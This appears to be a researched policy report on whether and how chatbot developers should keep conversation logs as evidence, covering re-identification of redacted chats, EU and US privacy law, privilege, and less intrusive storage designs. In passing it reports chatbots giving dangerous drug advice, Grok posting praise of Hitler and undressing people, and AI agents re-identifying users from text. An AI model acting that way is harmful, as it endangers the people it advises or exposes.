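Common redaction tools leave many people identifiable. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a range of tools on artificial medical appointments, chatbot conversations and meetings. They counted a person as identified if a model could recover something like a phone number, or enough traits that fewer than five Americans would share them. After redaction, the model could identify 44% of people on average when the details were in a standard form, and 69% when they were in an unusual form. Microsoft's Azure tool did best, at 22% and 33%, but it deleted a lot of harmless text. Presidio, a popular free tool, left 48% of people identifiable in an English test and 88% in the Spanish version.

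Wen and Li ran Presidio on 143 of their interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Afterward, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of them. The researchers then replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, which cut the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, although some models noticed the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details would also damage a chatbot transcript's value as evidence. If someone has changed a patient's age or medication, a doctor can no longer judge whether the chatbot's advice was safe.

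*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the trade-off on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had solved. The table gives results against the strongest of three attacking models. The researchers measured how much information survived by checking whether another model could still recover pairs of facts, one about the person's background and one about what they said.

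| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, short instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word changes, weakest privacy setting | 10 | 59.3% |
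| Random word changes, strongest privacy setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA first uses a web-searching model to find details that could identify someone, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. It probably offers the best compromise in the table, but it has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and a stronger model might identify more people.

Keeping 76% of the information may be enough for a sociologist studying how people use AI, but it is much less useful in a lawsuit, where the missing 24% could include a warning that decides the case. A rewritten transcript also no longer matches the hash of the original, so a commitment can't prove that it is genuine. Heavy masking caused problems for the publishers suing OpenAI, who received conversations with 19 billion pieces of text hidden.

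Replacing names and numbers with invented ones keeps a text readable. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial of 100 queries in which a language model tried to guess the original values and recovered none. The trial did not test whether the model could identify the person from the rest of the message.

A developer could go further and publish entirely artificial conversations that resemble real ones. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that such conversations overemphasized symptoms and diagnoses, said too little about people's lives, and were less emotionally volatile than real ones. Researchers could use artificial conversations to test privacy tools, but not as evidence of what a chatbot wrote to real users.

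### Summaries instead of transcripts

Developers can also publish patterns in conversations instead of the conversations themselves. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system for doing this and compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines attacks on the system, a model first writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, drops small groups (for example, those with fewer than 50 chats), and summarizes the rest. Finally, another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5.

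Clio can show that many people ask Claude about their health, or that speakers of different languages use it differently, which could help a regulator decide what to investigate. But a user can't use Clio to find out what Claude advised them. If 40 people got the same dangerous advice about salt, the rule against small groups, one of Clio's main privacy protections, could remove all trace of it. A summary of what users asked for also doesn't show whether the answers were right. Anthropic runs Clio on its own data and chooses what to publish, so outsiders can't check whether it has left anything out.

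### What has to be stored at the time

Some parts of a record can be produced later. If a developer keeps just one copy of each model's weights, an investigator can re-run the model years later to estimate how often it gives bad advice. But the parts listed in the table have to be saved when the model answers.

| What to store | Why nobody can reconstruct it later |
|---|---|
| The exact output, including tool actions | Another run may give a different answer |
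| Everything the model received: the prompt, earlier messages, system prompt, saved memories, and web pages or files it read | Users delete chats, companies change instructions, and web pages change |
| The exact model version and its numerical precision | A product name can cover many versions |
| The sampling settings and the seed | A checker can't repeat the random choices without them, and a company that picks the seed later can pick its answer |
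| The time, and a link to the user's account or receipt | Without a link, an injured person can't prove which conversation was theirs |

The version, settings and seed take up only a few dozen bytes, so the text accounts for nearly all of the storage. It also carries nearly all of the privacy risk. The last row conflicts with de-identification, which is meant to break the link between a conversation and a person. A developer could keep the original under tight access controls for a fixed time and give researchers a redacted copy.

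## How much retention privacy law allows

European privacy law sets no fixed limit on how long a company can keep a chat. The company must have a lawful reason to keep it and must erase it when that reason ends. A law that requires logging can be that reason, but the EU's highest court has repeatedly rejected laws that made companies store records about everybody. American law gives users weaker deletion rights and lets judges override them more easily.

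### The EU rules, applied to one deleted chat

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers information about any identifiable living person. Its storage limitation rule, Article 5(1)(e), lets a company keep such data in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes, as reproduced by the Carter Center.

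Article 6 of the GDPR lists the legal grounds for storing personal data. A developer can store a chat when its contract with the user requires it, for example so that she can reread old conversations. It can also rely on her consent, a legal duty, or a legitimate interest, such as catching misuse, that her interests don't outweigh. Storing health details requires a further justification under Article 9.

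Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. The exceptions listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* include data that a company needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Article 18 provides an alternative called restriction, under which the company stores the data but can do almost nothing else with them. A user can demand this if the company no longer needs the data but she needs them for a legal claim.

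Suppose Ms. Lindgren, who lives in Stockholm and takes a blood thinner, asks a chatbot on March 1 whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. It tells her this is fine, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. She deletes the chat on March 3, and on May 20 she goes to the hospital with internal bleeding.

| Date | No logging law | A law requires six months' retention |
|---|---|---|
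| March 3 | The company no longer needs the chat to provide the service, so it must erase it without undue delay | The legal duty blocks erasure; the company removes the chat from her account but stores it |
| April 2 | The company finishes erasing it, on a 30-day schedule | The company still has it |
| May 20 | She has nothing to ask for | She can request a copy under Article 15 and a restriction under Article 18 |
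| September 1 | | The company must erase the chat unless she has asked it to keep it for her claim |

Businesses keep contracts until the time limit for lawsuits has passed. Without a logging law, the company would find it much harder to justify keeping every chat in case someone sues, because the exception for legal claims covers only what is necessary and almost none of the billions of chats will lead to a claim. But if Ms. Lindgren had complained on March 20, the company would have had a good reason to save that one conversation, and she could have demanded that it do so.

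The logging law in the right-hand column would have to come from the EU or a member state. The EU's AI Act wouldn't be enough, because data protection law overrides its six-month logging rule. A foreign court order doesn't create this kind of legal obligation either, so OpenAI couldn't rely on the American order of May 2025 as such an obligation to justify keeping its European users' chats. It could still have argued that it needed the chats to defend a legal claim.

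The GDPR does not protect the dead, although member states can pass their own rules. Relatives therefore have no GDPR right to a dead user's chats, but a developer can't cite that user's GDPR rights as a reason to withhold them. It could still cite the rights of living people whom the chats mention.

Article 89 and related exceptions allow longer storage for archiving in the public interest and for research, with safeguards such as removing names where the work doesn't need them. These exceptions could help a national library that collects chatbots' public posts, or a university that collects donated chats. A developer can't keep everything just by calling its servers an archive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines in 2026 on what counts as scientific research, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific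 research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

### Rulings against keeping everyone's records

A 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the calls or messages, for six months to two years. The EU Court of Justice struck the directive down in 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The court objected that it covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to any crime, and set no proper limits on who could see the records.

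Sweden and Britain had similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the Court ruled that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention of such records, even for fighting serious crime. Countries could order targeted retention if they limited it to what was strictly necessary.

Later rulings added exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. It also allowed authorities to order companies to freeze records they already hold, much as the European Commission did with X's records about Grok. A short retention period does not by itself make a general retention duty lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and most other connection records for ten.

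The table applies the Court's tests to an imaginary law under which every developer would have to keep every transcript for two years.

| Test | What the Court looks for | A duty to keep every transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No less intrusive measure would do the job | Doubtful, since users could keep their own copies and developers could freeze disputed chats |
| Targeting | A link between the people covered and the purpose | None; almost nobody's chats will ever matter in a dispute |
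| Access control | Clear limits on access and, normally, prior approval by a court or independent body | Depends on the law's design |
| Duration | A period based on objective criteria | Two years would be hard to defend for every kind of chat |

Such a law would probably fail. It would go further than the laws the Court has rejected, because transcripts contain the content of people's conversations. In 2014 the Court found that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, partly because it did not cover content.

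A defender of the law could answer that these rulings concerned retention meant to help the police. A transcript that only the user or a judge could open threatens privacy less than a database for investigators. EU law already requires investment firms to record clients' phone calls about orders, and those recordings, like chatbot transcripts, capture what people said. But those calls concern a narrow kind of business, while people ask chatbots about anything.

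Two rulings suggest what a more modest law might look like. In 2022 the Court rejected a rule that kept all air passengers' booking data for five years, but accepted an initial six months. In 2024 it let France require general retention of internet addresses to pursue even minor offenses such as online piracy, provided that companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data. A law that required companies to store chats for six months, strictly separate from users' names, would have a better chance of being upheld, although chats are far more intimate than flight bookings or internet addresses.

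### Proposed changes to the GDPR in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal for a company just because somebody else could identify the person. A developer could have used this to argue that de-identified logs fall outside the GDPR once the developer transfers them to someone else.

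The member states rejected the narrower definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their position on October 21. That position keeps the current definition but clarifies when someone counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the privacy regulators had also opposed the narrower definition. An earlier Council working paper proposed asking the EDPB to specify when replacing names with codes is enough to stop outsiders from identifying people.

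A less noticed part of the package, on requests for copies of personal data, may matter more to people harmed by a chatbot. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse a request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. The Council's position also makes it easier to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. Under current law, a patient can demand medical records to sue a dentist, as the Court ruled in 2023. If the final text treated a lawsuit as an improper purpose, Ms. Lindgren could lose her simplest way of getting the transcript. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), from the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, and reports a trade-union institute's warning that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

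The changes were still only proposals in mid-November 2026. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament agrees on its own position.

### When de-identified logs are still personal data

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without telling the people who had written them. The EU's privacy watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor, found that the failure to tell them broke the rules, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice as *EDPS v SRB*.

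In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that coded data are not always personal data for everyone (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify the writers, but they remained personal data for the agency, which could match the codes to the names. The agency therefore had to tell people at the start who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

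The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. Many prompts are opinions, and many others describe the user's own life. The chatbot's answers are often personal data too. In an earlier case about an accountancy exam, the Court treated the examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data, so an answer about Ms. Lindgren's medicine would almost certainly be her personal data.

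A developer that de-identifies its logs but can still match them to accounts is in the same position as the agency and has to obey the GDPR in full, including the limits on storage. A university that receives the logs without the matching key might be exempt from those duties, but only if it could not realistically identify anyone by other means.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October 30, explain how to judge whether data are anonymous. Anonymous data should pass three tests. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them. If the data fail a test, the holder has to examine whether anyone could really be identified. The holder can ignore a method of identification that would take disproportionate time, money and labor.

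A detailed transcript will usually have difficulty meeting these tests. Lermen and colleagues found that an AI agent can now identify some forum users for $1 to $4 each, which is hardly a disproportionate expense. The EDPB adds that a contract forbidding identification should only supplement technical protection, because the parties can change the contract or ignore it. If some people in a dataset remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the holder treats the parts separately. A developer therefore can't call a set of a million redacted chats anonymous just because 97% of them can't be linked to a person.

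### Whether a commitment is personal data

A developer could erase a transcript and keep only a cryptographic commitment to it. The EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (July 2026) address this approach. A blockchain is a shared database whose entries are very hard to remove, but some of the advice is also useful for a log that one company runs.

According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a hash of personal data is still personal data, even with a salt (a long random number that stops people from guessing the content). Once the salt is deleted, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, if the salt never leaked and nobody breaks the hash function. The board is more confident about a "perfectly hiding" cryptographic commitment. It says that after the company deletes the original text and the secret value needed to open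 the commitment, the commitment is "useless" for recovering or even recognizing the data.

A salted SHA-256 hash is not perfectly hiding in the strict sense, because its secrecy depends on the strength of the hash function and the limits of computers. A Pedersen commitment is. It has the form

C = gᵐ·hʳ

where m is a number that stands for the transcript, such as its hash, r is a random secret number, and g and h are fixed public values. For every other transcript there is some r that gives exactly the same C, so even an infinitely fast computer could not tell which transcript the company had used.

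That property makes the evidence less secure, because the company is kept from cheating only by its inability to work out how g and h are related. A powerful enough quantum computer could work this out, and the company could then match an old commitment to a false transcript. No commitment can both hide a chat perfectly and make such a substitution impossible. A developer therefore has to choose whether the privacy of deleted chats or the reliability of the evidence would survive if the mathematics were one day broken.

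The company could also delete the individual commitment along with the text if the user's phone stores the chat, the salt and the short proof that links them to that night's published root, a single value that covers all the day's chats. The user could still prove what the chatbot wrote, and the root alone could hardly count as information about any one of a billion people. The log should contain no account numbers or other identifiers, because the EDPB treats those as personal data too.

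### Deletion and disclosure in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own, and California's is the best known. Californians can tell a large business to delete the personal information it has collected from them, and it normally has 45 days to respond. Broad exceptions let the business keep what it needs for security, fixing errors, complying with the law, defending itself in court, or internal uses that customers would reasonably expect.

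A logging law would therefore easily override a Californian's deletion request. The US Constitution would probably limit access to the logs more than it would limit the government's power to make companies keep them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object before a neutral judge. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records.

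The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, limits when providers of communication and online storage can disclose customers' content, but it may not cover chatbots. Congress was thinking of email, where a company carries a message from one person to another. When someone writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI's own system answers, so OpenAI could claim to be the addressee, and the act lets an addressee agree to disclosure. Chatbots could instead count as a remote computing service, which stores or processes data for customers. But the act protects content held by such a service only if the company isn't allowed to use it for other purposes, and many developers train models on chats.

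If the US Stored Communications Act applies to AI chats, police generally need a warrant to read a chat, but they can first tell the company to preserve it for 90 days, renewable once, without a judge. Private litigants can't demand preservation this way. Courts have held that the act doesn't let litigants obtain content from a provider with an ordinary civil subpoena, so they have to get it from the user or with the user's consent.

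The estate of the woman killed in the Adams case might therefore need permission from whoever manages her son's estate. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in 2017 that the person managing an estate can consent to the release of the dead person's emails. If the act doesn't apply to chatbots, ordinary discovery rules do, and they make the chats easier to get for both someone harmed by a chatbot and a hostile ex-husband.

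### Whether chats are privileged

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" and wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (VentureBeat, 2025). A legal privilege lets someone keep a confidential conversation out of court, even if it is relevant. OpenAI was then fighting the order to preserve its users' deleted chats.

American judges have not created a privilege for chatbot conversations, but two rulings from February 2026 show how existing protections can apply. In *United States v. Heppner*, a finance executive charged with fraud had used Claude to work on his defense and later sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, the lawyers had not told Heppner to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose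 users' data to the authorities.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman in Michigan who was suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The magistrate judge refused to make her hand over the material, relying on the rule that protects what people prepare for a lawsuit. People normally lose that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. The judge considered ChatGPT a tool, so using it did not count as such a disclosure.

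These are trial-court decisions and don't bind other judges. They also involved different protections, so they conflict less than they seem. Rakoff's reasoning does suggest that users will find it harder to argue in court that their chats were confidential if the developer keeps them longer and its terms reserve more rights to share them.

In its filing against producing 20 million chats, OpenAI complains of a double standard. The same court had refused to make The New York Times hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, for which the newspaper claimed reporters' privilege. Ordinary users had no chance to object. The complaint is fair, although a newspaper's dealings with its sources have a special legal status that most people's chats lack.

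An AI privilege would be useful for evidence only if it belonged to the user. A patient can waive medical privilege and usually does so, at least in part, by suing over an injury. An injured ChatGPT user could do the same, and OpenAI would have to produce the transcript. If the developer could claim the privilege itself, it could use its customers' privacy to withhold evidence of its product's mistakes. Cases like Adams would remain difficult because legal and medical privileges normally survive the death of the client or patient.

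### How stored chats can harm users

*For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025) describes the danger that retained chats pose to people who have escaped an abusive partner. A woman might ask a chatbot how to get a restraining order or whether her abuser can see her phone records. In a custody dispute, the abuser's lawyer could use the chats to attack her credibility or her fitness as a parent. Under federal law, many victim-service organizations need her written consent to share what she tells them, but those rules mostly don't cover a general chatbot, and HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, usually doesn't either.

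Torek works for a national network against domestic violence and knows these risks well, but gives no example of a court using a retained chat in this way. One close parallel is a 2022 case in which Nebraska police used a warrant to get Facebook messages between a mother and her teenage daughter about abortion pills. Both later went to jail. Someone who had asked a chatbot about such pills would have left a similar record.

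Breaches are better documented. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that an app called Chat & Ask AI had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. In the worst case of this general kind, which involved human therapists, a hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 demanded money from the patients themselves. Some of their therapy notes ended up online.

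Each additional month of storage increases the amount of data a thief could steal. The added risk is hard to estimate because many users never delete anything, so their whole histories are already on the company's servers. A retention duty most affects people who chose to delete, and they probably had more to keep private than the average user.

No published study appears to have tested whether people ask a chatbot different things when they know it will keep the conversation. Research on other technologies suggests that some would. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013. In a 2008 German poll of about 1,000 people, roughly half said they would not contact a marriage counselor, therapist or drug clinic by phone or email because of a new data-retention law. Opponents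 of the law helped commission that poll, and people don't always do what they tell pollsters. Penney measured actual behavior, but people were reacting to government spying, not to a company's storage policy.

OpenAI could study the question with data it already has. It began keeping deleted chats in mid-May 2025 but didn't tell users until June 5, according to VentureBeat. Enterprise customers were exempt. If the share of health or legal questions fell after June 5 among ordinary users but not among Enterprise users, the announcement would be the likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups use ChatGPT for different things, but it would be better evidence than anything now available.

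A retention law could weaken accountability as well as privacy. If users who fear exposure tell AI systems less, the law could leave fewer records of dangerous advice than before. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1996 when it recognized a privilege for psychotherapy, partly because patients who feared exposure would say less and the evidence courts wanted would never exist.

### Designs that keep less

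Several designs would preserve some evidence without keeping all data about all users. The table shows what each would do for Ms. Lindgren, who needed her chat 78 days after deleting it.

| Design | Would her chat be available on May 20? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all chats for 90 days and flagged ones for two years | Yes, with 10 days left | Covers everybody; harm that appears later is lost |
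| Give each user a signed copy and erase the company's | Only if she kept it | People who delete a chat rarely keep a copy |
| Keep all chats for six months in sealed storage | Yes, at her request or by court order | The sealed data still exist and can be demanded |
| Keep a random 1 in 1,000 chats | Almost certainly not | Useless for individual claims |
| Keep public posts but let users erase private chats | No | Ignores most personal harm |

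Short general storage with longer storage for flagged chats resembles what Anthropic already does. Its weakness is that a safety filter would probably miss the bad advice about ibuprofen or table salt but would flag chats about suicide, so the company would keep some of the most sensitive chats longest. A complaint from the user would be a better trigger. A button marked "this answer harmed me" could freeze the conversation at once, and it would fit easily with the right to restriction in Article 18.

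Signed copies held by users raise the fewest problems under the GDPR, because the company can erase everything it holds. A copy on the company's servers may be safer, though, for a woman whose partner searches her phone.

Sealed storage could use a key split into three parts, held by the user, the developer and an independent custodian such as a court office. Any two could open the chat. Ms. Lindgren and the custodian could do so over the developer's objection, and if she had died, a judge could order the developer and the custodian to do it. After six months, the custodian and the developer would destroy their parts. But the developer sees every chat when it produces the answer, so users would have to trust it not to keep another copy. A government could also order the holders to open millions of chats at once. The EDPB points out that encrypted personal data remain personal data, so a law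 would still have to authorize the storage.

Sampling is good for measuring how a system behaves. If a developer handles a billion chats a day and keeps one in a thousand, it keeps a million chats a day. If 1 in 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice, a day's sample should include about 100 such chats, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. The developer could remove the names, since nobody would need to find a particular person's chat.

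The case for keeping copies is much stronger for public posts than for private conversations. When Grok praised Hitler on X, anyone could read the posts, and neither xAI nor X had a privacy interest in deleting them. The users who prompted Grok had some privacy interest, as did anyone its posts attacked or digitally undressed. A rule could require the platform to keep the chatbot's posts for several years and hide the names of private individuals from most researchers.

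Companies can also limit what they disclose after a dispute begins. OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million chats for the publishers' articles and hand over only the matches, along with automatic classifications of the rest. The publishers and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations would match, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The proposal would have protected nearly every user's privacy. But the publishers would have had to trust search tools run by the company they were suing, and they now accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about those tools. A neutral expert could run the searches instead.

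### Objections and replies

Privacy advocates object most strongly to breaking a promise of deletion. Torek argues that survivors need rights a court can't override, and that platforms should at least warn users when a legal duty may prevent a chat from being deleted. Supporters of logging can easily accept such a warning. If Ms. Lindgren knows that "delete" means "hide now and erase in six months," she can decide what to type. OpenAI's users went three weeks without knowing about the court order, which is difficult to defend on any view.

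Privacy advocates and supporters of retention disagree about people who would still want immediate erasure. Supporters of retention point out that developers also benefit from it, because a company that erases everything quickly will face fewer lawsuits it can lose, but that doesn't justify keeping a rape victim's questions against her wishes. Privacy advocates add that de-identification won't solve the problem. As OpenAI told the court, removing names from a chat about someone's immigration status or finances doesn't make the rest of it less private.

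A retention duty is easier to defend if users can opt out of it for a particular chat. Most people would probably keep the default, so most of the evidence would survive, and someone in danger could still erase a conversation immediately. But the opt-out would also let users erase some of the conversations that matter most, including chats about suicide that a teenager hides from his parents.
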